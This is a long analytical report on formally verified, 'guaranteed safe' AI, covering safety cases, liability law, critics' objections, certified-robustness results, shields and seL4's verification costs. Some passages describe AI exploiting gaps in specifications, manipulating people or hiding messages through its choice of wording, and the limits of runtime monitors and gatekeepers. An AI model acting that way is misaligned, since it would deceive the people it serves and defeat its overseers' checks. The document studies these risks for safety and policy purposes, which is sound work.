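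President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. The White House accord of September is also voluntary, so it cannot make proof a legal condition. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by an advocacy group, urged the administration to publish the framework behind the June order. Publication would matter even more if the government required proof, since outsiders can't judge a proof against a standard they haven't seen.

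OpenAI made the most demanding recent proposal from industry in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error against a score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such a case could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

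Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if staff fail to acknowledge an urgent alert in time. This procedure is stricter than a check before release and applies earlier. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. But the people with the veto work for the developer, so the procedure doesn't solve the externality problem. A law could keep the procedure and give a veto to someone outside the company.

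### Bans, capture and poor specifications

Nobody can currently prove that a general-purpose language model will never cause serious harm, so a law that required such a proof before release would amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome that. Aguirre hopes that strict liability will lead companies to hold off on developing full artificial general intelligence until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. But if legislators want a ban, they should probably enact one openly, so that people can debate what they would be giving up.

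Legislators who don't want a ban can limit the proof requirement to cases where somebody can write a useful specification. The DNA company could have to prove that its software always enforces the controlled list, bound the risk from dangerous sequences not on the list, and defend the whole arrangement in a safety case. Dalrymple and colleagues also favour cheaper tests alongside stronger guarantees while the harder methods mature. A mixed law would not provide certainty about the whole system, but a regulator could apply it now.

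Large companies might also shape the rules to keep out competitors. A compliance cost of £20 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns £20 billion a year, but 40 per cent for one that earns £50 million. Large companies also have a way to influence the rules, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi, plan to form a body that sets safety standards by early 2027. Aguirre himself proposes that groups of companies work with governments and non-profit organisations on the standards for liability.

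Formal proof reduces this danger in one respect, because a valid proof passes the checker whether it comes from a small company or a large one. But incumbents could still influence the specification, for instance by writing it around a design that only they use. Public specifications would make this easier to detect. Thresholds would also help smaller firms. Aguirre would exempt systems from strict liability if they use less than about a tenth of the computation his limits allow. He would not exempt open models from safety standards, since users can remove their safeguards.

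The hardest problem is that a system can satisfy its specification and still do harm. Someone could redesign a toxin so that no stretch of 50 letters matches the controlled list, and the DNA company's proof would remain valid while its machines made the toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that what people write in a specification often differs substantially from what they mean. More capable AI makes these differences more dangerous because it can search for profitable or harmful actions that the rules happen to permit.

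A stricter specification would catch more redesigned toxins, but it would also block more legitimate research. Regulators can ask developers to justify the specification in a safety case and to update it when someone finds a gap. They also need to decide how much legal protection a proof should give. If it gave complete immunity, a developer who discovered a gap would have little financial reason to report it. Under Aguirre's narrower exemption, a developer with a provably safe system escapes strict liability but is still subject to ordinary liability for fault. Victims of the toxin could still sue the DNA company if it knew that its list was inadequate and kept taking orders.

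## The case that the cost is too high and the agreement will not come

Sceptics doubt that verified-only AI can compete, because nobody can write a usable specification for much of the work that people want AI to do. The best-known versions of this argument are Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson also doubt that anyone can prove much about the physical world. If they are right, verified AI could do even less of that work.

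Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that he says about a million developers use. In his talk, he called using AI to write verified software instead of deploying generally capable AI "uncompetitive", because he does not expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would gladly use the software where it does perform better. "But I think there will be a residual" of tasks where it doesn't, he said, and someone has to deal with the risks there.

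An engineer at a company that translates contracts can write a program that checks whether every sum of money in the original also appears in the translation, and can prove that the program works. But nobody can write down formally what makes a translation faithful, so the company will use a neural network to translate. Hatfield-Dodds did not estimate how much work across the economy would still need neural networks for this reason. The history of translation software supports him somewhat, because programmers spent decades writing explicit rules and neural networks then outperformed those rules. However, people wrote those rules, and AI may write better ones.

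Dickson explains why language is hard to specify. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether the recipient will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the world model should include. Checking that an output is true isn't enough either, because an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A model of a power grid can allow for every level of demand within a range, but this approach doesn't work for advice. If a model of advice allowed the listener to respond in any way at all, some responses would be harmful, and the verifier would have to reject every message. Persuasion is harder still, because the purpose of the product is to change what the listener does.

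Dickson also argues that if proofs that a drone cannot cause harm were practical, we should already see some, because they would be very valuable even without any new worries about AI. This is good evidence of how hard such proofs have been, but weaker evidence of how hard they will be, since AI has made proofs much easier to find. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, supports him on specification. Automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, and a proof about a mistranslated requirement creates false confidence.

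### A narrow rule or a universal one

Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments. He complained that advocates argue for the approach's feasibility using well-understood, closed domains, but argue for its importance using the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI, though he granted that these are often different advocates. If he is right, a regime that allows only verified AI faces a dilemma, because advocates have argued that guarantees are feasible for one kind of system and important for another.

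Suppose AI could do 100 kinds of work in a country, each worth £1 billion a year, and engineers can write usable specifications for 20 of them. A law that requires proof only for those 20 leaves the other £80 billion of work open to unrestricted AI, with whatever dangers that brings. If the law requires proof for everything, AI can't legally do the other 80 kinds of work. The country then gives up £80 billion a year that its rivals can still earn, so it has a strong reason to refuse such a law unless they accept the same rule.

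The same problem affects smaller proposals, such as proving that mechanisms like prediction markets work as designed. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* thought this feasible but pointed out that it would do little about AI-created bioweapons.

One solution would be to require proof wherever AI is dangerous, even in poorly understood domains, and leave AI unrestricted elsewhere. Omohundro suggested something like this for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would block everything else. This specification is easy to write because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a new sequence would do. But there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of just 50 letters, and a researcher who designs a new protein will usually need a sequence that isn't on the list and have to wait for the board to approve it.

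Ammann proposed a less restrictive test, which would block a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. She acknowledged that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Both proposals make a poorly understood domain manageable by forbidding some harmless uses. Losing those uses is probably acceptable for DNA, where few people place orders and a mistake could kill millions.

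Safety is much harder to guarantee for language, and some of the danger lies there. Ammann's approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to talk to directly, partly because it could model and exploit human psychology. A second commenter on her post doubted that the approach could handle this danger, unless the plan was not to build such AI or to use it only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions. If the latter, the commenter asked "what fraction of economically valuable work this corresponds to".

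The uniqueness condition comes from Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only between giving that answer and declining, so it has at most one bit of information with which to influence anyone. There is only one way to put a list of different names in alphabetical order, but a letter explaining a diagnosis has countless acceptable versions, and an AI could choose among them to manipulate the patient. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the AI's choice contains. But English carries roughly one bit per character, so a 100-word letter contains about 500 bits, and nobody knows how many bits are safe.

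### Many narrow applications

Ammann concedes that her approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out. For example, suppose each of 100,000 households uses one kilowatt on average, give or take one kilowatt. If they vary independently, their total will usually be within about 0.3 per cent of 100 megawatts, although the use of any single household is very uncertain. (Real households vary together on a cold evening, so the model needs a wider margin.)

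That leaves work such as managing electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. Ammann argues that scientists understand enough about many valuable domains, "more than you might think at first sight". Each application may be narrow, but the same workflow can produce them for many domains, so together they could have a wide reach. She adds that some would make critical infrastructure safer from unrestricted AI.

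She is right that narrow products can add up. Most business software is narrow too, and companies depend on it for much of their work. But the workflow can produce applications only for tasks that someone can model and specify, which limits its coverage. Building more applications brings coverage closer to that limit without showing where the limit is. The commenter had asked where it is, and her reply explains only how verified AI could reach it.

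Counting the domains that verified systems cover also overstates how much work they can do. Suppose a supply-chain manager spends 10 hours a week deciding how much stock to order and 30 hours negotiating with suppliers, reading messages and explaining shortages. A verified system might take over only the ordering decisions, but a count of domains would list all of supply-chain management as covered. Under a strict verified-only rule, the system couldn't explain its orders in free prose, because nobody could formally check the explanation.

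In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro made the much stronger claim that an AI accepting only formal problems and returning solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. If so, coverage would be close to complete. Elsewhere he cites Gödel's completeness theorem as showing that every safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. But the theorem applies to statements that follow from written axioms. It doesn't help anyone formally define "this advice is not manipulative", and it doesn't ensure that a proof is short enough to find.

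Two other claims suggest that coverage could grow. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger fraction of their knowledge. Verified code could then cover more skills, but an engineer who extracted a network's knowledge of how to write a persuasive letter would still not know which letters to forbid. In the abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, the speaker claims to have efficient methods for certifying properties of chatbots, including the risk of catastrophic conversations. If these methods can bound how often a chatbot causes one particular kind of disaster, they could support a law based on risk bounds, and Ammann may have conceded too much. But they would not let a gatekeeper decide whether each piece of advice is harmless.

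Nobody appears to have published an estimate of coverage. The closest figures come from Ammann at ARIA, who wrote in 2026 that the programme targets problems worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once solutions are mature. She lists about 40 example domains, from compilers to clinical trials. If each were worth £500 million a year to Britain, the total would be £20 billion. If unrestricted AI added a tenth to Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, or £300 billion, coverage would be about 7 per cent.

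This is only an illustration, because the list is incomplete, £500 million may be far too low for secure software, and nobody knows what unrestricted AI will be worth. But it gives supporters a target. To reach 20 per cent coverage under the same assumptions, the 40 domains would have to be worth an average of £1.5 billion each.

### Why sceptics expect no agreement

If coverage is low, a universal rule depends on rivals agreeing to give up most of what AI could do for them. They would also have to let others check their systems. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system that the proof describes, so checking would require continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware, source code and design documents. Dickson writes that this is "not something that frontier AI labs are likely to agree to", and that such access would create its own security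 risks. States that use AI for intelligence or defence would presumably be even more reluctant.

Ammann replies that cryptography and special hardware could tie a proof to a particular system. She also thinks proofs could help rivals reach agreement, because they could check the proofs without trusting each other, and sometimes without seeing the secrets behind them. This answers part of Dickson's objection, because a country that can check for cheating has less reason to fear it. But even if every rival complied, the country would lose the £80 billion in the earlier example, so it would agree only if it valued the added safety more than that.

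Some evidence for the sceptics' forecast comes from supporters. Ammann came to think that a timely consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, and ARIA's programme turned to making society more resilient instead. This is one agency's judgement about timing, and a serious accident could change what governments will accept. But ARIA had good reason to want the agreement, so its loss of confidence is stronger evidence than a critic's doubt.

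### Proof as one safeguard among several

Both critics still see a use for formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds considers it an important part of a portfolio of safety methods. Dickson expects it to help make cars and drones safer and to find bugs in the software that runs power plants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that proofs can secure a substantial share of vulnerable components, though they cannot eliminate every risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a safety case, alongside others such as expert judgement.

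The translation company could work this way today. It could prove that its software catches every missing sum of money, test the neural network on sample contracts and have a lawyer read the most important clauses. It could keep translating even though nobody can specify a faithful translation, so low coverage would limit how much the proofs protect but not how much work the company can do. It also wouldn't need its competitors' agreement, since it could use proofs only where they were worth the cost.

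In return, the company accepts that most of its AI's output reaches customers without a guarantee. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI think that gives up too much. Omohundro calls the general approach "not optional", because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Ammann's position is closer to her critics'. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but she does not claim it solves all of AI risk and wants to combine it with other methods. Her main remaining disagreement with her critics is about deployment, because she thinks developers of AI above some threshold of risk or capability should have to demonstrate strong safety guarantees.

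That condition is hard to meet with current methods. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while keeping the AI useful. Only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, had reached production use, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely. This is only one study, but two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern.

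Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring too, but says it would be pointless if advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This is unfair to Ammann, whose guarantees hold only if the world model is right, and monitoring helps to detect when it isn't. Hatfield-Dodds's charge that the whole agenda is "vaporware" has held up better. Another commenter thought the charge premature, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had appeared less than a year earlier and ARIA and others were funding projects that could serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the comparison between certified and uncertified controllers that might have proved Hatfield-Dodds wrong.

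## Accuracy and performance lost in certified neural networks and controllers

The comparison that ARIA cancelled would have measured how much performance a controller loses when it must come with a guarantee. Researchers have measured similar losses in smaller systems. Image classifiers that come with proofs about their answers lose a lot of accuracy. Simulated robots and game players that act through a filter that blocks dangerous moves often lose little performance, and a few learn better than they would without it.

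### What a robustness certificate promises

Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a neural network mislabel it. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a single image, no change within a stated distance will alter the network's label.

Researchers measure the distance in two main ways. The ℓ∞ measure limits how much each colour value in the image can change, for example to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 measure limits the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

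These distances are small. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 categories, typically has 150,528 colour values after resizing. An ℓ2 distance of 1 lets an attacker change every value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, or change a single value from 0 to 255.

A network's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Its empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after researchers attack each image with known methods. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images that the network labels correctly and that are provably robust at the stated distance.

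Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, known attacks fool it on 20 of those, and proofs cover 50. Its standard accuracy is 90 per cent, its empirical robust accuracy 70 and its certified accuracy 50. On another 20 images, known attacks fail but there is no proof of robustness, so a better attack might fool the network or a better verifier might certify them.

Making a neural network robust reduces its accuracy, even if the robustness is not proved. Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to this trade-off in 2018. One explanation is that faint patterns help a network to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can erase them with small changes, so a robust network can't rely on them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a 2019 result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. A network trained to resist attacks correctly labelled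 84.92 per cent of unaltered images and 56.61 per cent of attacked ones. Leading ordinary networks correctly label about 99 per cent of the unaltered images.

The size of the loss depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its baselines from both leaderboards of the most accurate models and published results for the same architectures. Comparing networks with the same architecture gives a better estimate of the loss caused by robustness itself. But the leaderboard comparison matters more for economic competitiveness, because a buyer who doesn't need a certificate can choose any model.

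### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation can certify an image by passing a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Each colour value becomes an interval with a centre and a half-width. At each layer, the method multiplies the centres by the network's weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of those weights. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the image is certified. The method takes roughly twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass through the network. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading recent methods of training networks for certification are built around interval bound propagation.

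The intervals are usually too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer. Training that keeps the intervals narrow therefore also suppresses harmless weights. This over-regularises the network, making it simpler and less accurate than robustness requires.

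Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a recent version of this method. When each colour value could change by 2 steps, one network had a standard accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. For changes of 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent.

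The 2019 network, whose robustness was not proven, resisted attacks of about 8 steps and still labelled almost 85 per cent of unaltered images correctly. That is about 14 percentage points below the best ordinary networks, and the certified network was another 28 points lower. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the proof reduced accuracy more than the robustness did.

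Some certificates are missing only because the verifier ran out of time. A wider version of the 2-step network had higher standard accuracy (85.37 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (60.28 per cent). The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14.33 per cent of the images, compared with 6.58 per cent for the narrower network. If every unresolved image were robust, the wider network would score about 74.6 per cent and the narrower one 72.6, so these results don't show which is more robust. The verifier spent about 400 hours of computing on the wider network's unresolved images alone.

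### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change when its input changes. With a constant of 1, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. Suppose such a network labels a photograph "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and the score is 0.6. No change to the input smaller than 0.6 can make the score negative, so the certified radius is 0.6. More generally, the radius is the size of the score divided by the constant. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), such a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

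Engineers can't easily calculate the exact constant for a deep network, so they multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper limit. Ten layers, each with a constant of 2, give a limit of 1,024. The photograph's certified radius then falls to about 0.0006, even if the network's true constant is far lower. Designers avoid this by using layers that preserve distances, as a rotation does, which keeps the product at 1.

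The restriction limits what the network can express, because it can't give two similar images very different scores even when they belong to different categories. Hu and colleagues write that these networks often underfit even small collections of images, failing to learn patterns that an ordinary network would learn. Designers also have no straightforward way to limit the Lipschitz constant of attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind current language models.

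Hu and colleagues replaced attention with an operation that shifts parts of the image data by one position, and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters, compared with 32 million or fewer in most earlier systems. Their best CIFAR-10 network, which also trained on synthetic images, had a standard accuracy of 92.7 per cent. Its certified accuracy was 81.7 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42.

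ImageNet was much harder. The largest network had a standard accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 0.14. BEiT-large, an ordinary classifier, gets 88.6 per cent right, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). The certified network makes nearly four times as many mistakes despite having over six times as many parameters. When Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 instead, standard accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent and certified accuracy to 22.4 per cent.

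Larger networks reduce these losses. In a test with 400 ImageNet categories, a sixteenfold increase in parameters raised standard accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. But ordinary networks also improve with size, so this doesn't show that certified networks will match them.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify the labels of almost any existing classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and reports the most common label. Noisy copies of a slightly altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so a small alteration can't change the reported label if a large majority of the copies received it.

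Cohen and colleagues proved the standard bound in 2019:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified ℓ2 radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With the same σ, R falls to about 0.13 if p is 0.6, and there is no certificate if p is 0.5 or less.

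This is the two-class bound, which assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival label. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.1, the general formula gives a radius of 0.45, compared with 0.26 from the two-class bound.

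The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample. Researchers often use 10,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, this shows only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits R to 1.60 when σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 1.90.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report this effect in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* for a BEiT classifier that first uses a program to denoise each noisy copy. It correctly labelled 74.4 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images with σ = 0.5 and 56.0 per cent with σ = 1.

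Sun and colleagues used a second network to choose the noise level for each image. This certified 48.0 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 41.0 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. Fixed noise of 0.5 certified 52.4 per cent at a radius of 1 but none at a radius of 2, where the adaptive method certified 17.0 per cent.

Sampling makes certification slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 image with fixed noise. A car whose camera produced ten such images a second would need about 140 of these cards to certify every image as it arrived, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

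Newer methods are much faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (*RRISE*, 2026) trained a second network to predict the certified radius in one pass, and came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from full sampling. The savings made up for the extra training after about 100,000 images. However, their method needs calibration on sample images, and guarantees of that type normally assume that later images resemble the sample, an assumption that an attacker has good reason to break.

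### The results compared

The interval results below come from Ladner and colleagues, the Lipschitz results from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results from Sun and colleagues, who tested an earlier fixed-noise method as a baseline. All accuracies are percentages.

| Images | Method | Distance | Ordinary model, standard accuracy | Certified model, standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Computation per certificate |
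|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Interval training | ℓ∞, 2 steps | about 99 | 83.5 | 66.0 | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval training | ℓ∞, 8 steps | about 99 | 57.2 | 35.5 | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | ℓ2, 0.42 | about 99 | 92.7 | 55.8 | One pass |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 | about 99 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 10,000 passes |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | ℓ2, 0.14 | 88.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | One pass |
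| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | ℓ2, 1 | 88.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 | One pass |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 88.6 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10,000 passes |

Smoothing performs slightly better than the table shows. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports a gain of up to 6.4 per cent over the same baseline on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network certifies almost as many images as smoothing does, at a slightly smaller radius and with far less computation. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network at a radius of 1. If a classifier's value were proportional to its standard accuracy, the smoothed ImageNet classifier would be worth 84 per cent as much as an ordinary one, before counting the extra computation. It would be worth much less than that to a buyer who loses money on every mistake, because it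 makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary classifier.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

In the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, teams run their tools on the same problems with equally expensive hardware. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. It appeared in only 18 problems, and some of these allowed changes to a single pixel, so its size is weak evidence of how large a network a tool can fully verify.

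Transformers were far smaller. Two that classify CIFAR-10 images had about 70,000 parameters each, because researchers had reduced the number of layers to make verification practical. The two models' standard accuracy was only about 60 per cent.

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up solved 3,108, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. This suggests that AI can greatly reduce the work of building verifiers. The result is weaker evidence that AI can extend verifiers to much larger networks, since the runner-up relied mostly on known techniques.

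Several tools also gave wrong answers or failed to supply valid counterexamples, and one did so in 94 cases. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they declare a property true, so that users wouldn't have to trust the whole verifier.

One set of problems resembles the earlier grid example. Its networks, which have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, predict how to run a power system. It is hard for the networks to meet every limit on lines, generators and voltages exactly, so the tools check only that the worst violation stays within a tolerance when demand varies. A grid operator would have to decide whether that tolerance is safe.

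### Shields

A shield is a filter between a controller and its environment. It uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk that each action will lead to an unsafe state, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. A shield closely resembles the gatekeeper, although researchers usually test shields in much simpler environments.

Most of the experiments use controllers that learn by trial and error. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. With a shield, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely broke the safety rule, while the unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept sliding into the lava. In another task, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its rewards stayed low. The shield let the agent concentrate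 on the task because it didn't have to learn by trial and error which moves would get it caught. These results support Dalrymple's expectation that a verifier could improve training.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that learned from recorded data. In the video game Pacman, the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one. Given more data, the shielded and unshielded agents performed equally well across the benchmarks, so the shield had not ruled out good strategies. But every unsafe state in these benchmarks carried a negative reward, so a shield that prevents accidents would naturally score well.

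The result can be different when the riskier action earns a higher reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a short route with a 2 per cent chance of collision and 8 points for a safe detour, and a shield forbids the short route. If the robot loses 50 points for a collision, the short route is worth 9 points on average, so the shield lowers the average score by one point. If it loses 200, the short route is worth only 6, and the shield raises the average score by two. A company that doesn't pay for the damage it causes will therefore measure a larger performance loss than the loss to society.

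*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields may reduce performance when risky behaviour earns higher rewards. Its shield learned its model during training, and in some environments each update to the shield lowered the agent's rewards until the agent adapted. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) prove that their shield leaves the best strategy available if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Electricity demand and human drivers don't behave that way, so the proof covers few of the systems that companies would want to control.

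### Learned certificates and backup controllers

Engineers can also train a network to act as a barrier certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and have a verifier check it. The competition included nine such control tasks, each with two to six state variables, such as position and speed, and networks of at most about 4,000 parameters. The proof must hold for every state in the region, which usually becomes much harder as the number of variables grows, and a national grid has thousands of variables.

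Another problem required proof that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. To make verification easier, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so the proof applies to the approximation. These problems test whether a tool can finish the proof, which provides evidence about scale. They don't compare the drone's flight with its flight under an unverified controller, so they provide no evidence about lost performance.

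A simplex design leaves the main controller unverified and adds a verified backup, with a switch that gives the backup control when the system nears danger. Average performance depends mainly on how well the backup performs and how often it takes over. If the backup performs 70 per cent as well as the main controller and runs 5 per cent of the time, the system keeps 98.5 per cent of the main controller's performance. If the backup runs 40 per cent of the time, the system keeps 88 per cent.

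The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. A drone flying towards a wall must switch to the backup before it is too close to stop. If its engineers allow for stronger gusts of wind, it has to switch earlier and spends more time on the slower backup.

### Why a gatekeeper's losses could differ

Certifying a network's robustness involves restricting the function it computes or replacing it with a vote over the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. A gatekeeper leaves the network unchanged and rejects some of its outputs. The fall in ImageNet accuracy from 88.6 to 57.0 per cent therefore doesn't imply that a grid controller would lose a third of its performance if it used a gatekeeper. The controller could use the most capable network available, and its losses would come from rejected commands, missed deadlines and time spent on the backup.

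Those losses could also be larger than those in the table. Robustness is unusually easy to specify because it requires only that a label stay the same. A gatekeeper for a supply chain would need a model of suppliers, warehouses and transport, and each margin for error in that model would rule out some useful plans.

The classifier results apply more directly when a gatekeeper depends on a neural network for its information. A grid operator can read line flows from meters, but a self-driving car has to find pedestrians in camera images. If the car's vision network misses a pedestrian, the gatekeeper may approve a dangerous turn even though its proof is valid. Certifying the vision network would make it less vulnerable to small changes in the image, with roughly the losses shown in the table, but the network could still miss a pedestrian in an unaltered image.

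Shields are the closest comparison because they also check actions before they take effect. But the agents in these experiments usually trained with the shield in place and learned to work within its limits. A company that puts a gatekeeper around a general-purpose model would probably see many more rejected actions at first. The company could pay to train the model on the gatekeeper's decisions, or leave the model unchanged and use the backup more often.

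## What formally verified software has cost in labour and speed

A gatekeeper's proof checker and backup controller are conventional programs, and engineers have been trying to prove such programs correct since the 1970s. Proving a program correct takes labour, which counts towards the added cost, c, in the formula for relative value. The finished program may also run more slowly than an unverified one, which would lower its performance, g. The best-documented projects took a great deal of labour but usually lost little speed.

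### The labour behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. Klein (2009) and his colleagues proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof, including its libraries, ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every verified line of C.

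*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, 2014) gives the fullest account of the labour. Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5, more than nine times as much. About 9 of those went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into proofs about seL4.

Klein expected that a team repeating the exercise for a new kernel would need about 8 person-years, 6 of them for verification. He compared this with 4 person-years, half as much, which a standard formula based on the number of lines predicts for an unverified kernel of this size. But his own team wrote the seL4 code in 2.2 person-years, so an equally efficient competitor could skip the proof and use little more than a quarter of the labour.

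Formal verification compares better with conventional high-assurance development. Klein put the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line, and the cost of a repeat at $127. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security certification scheme, was $1,000 per line. The 2009 paper mistakenly gave $10,000, which made seL4 look nearly 28 times cheaper instead of about three times. A rule of thumb is weak evidence, but it suggests that a customer who already pays for high assurance could get a proof for less. A customer who would otherwise buy ordinary software would pay much more, since writing seL4 without the proof cost about $35 per line at the same labour rate.

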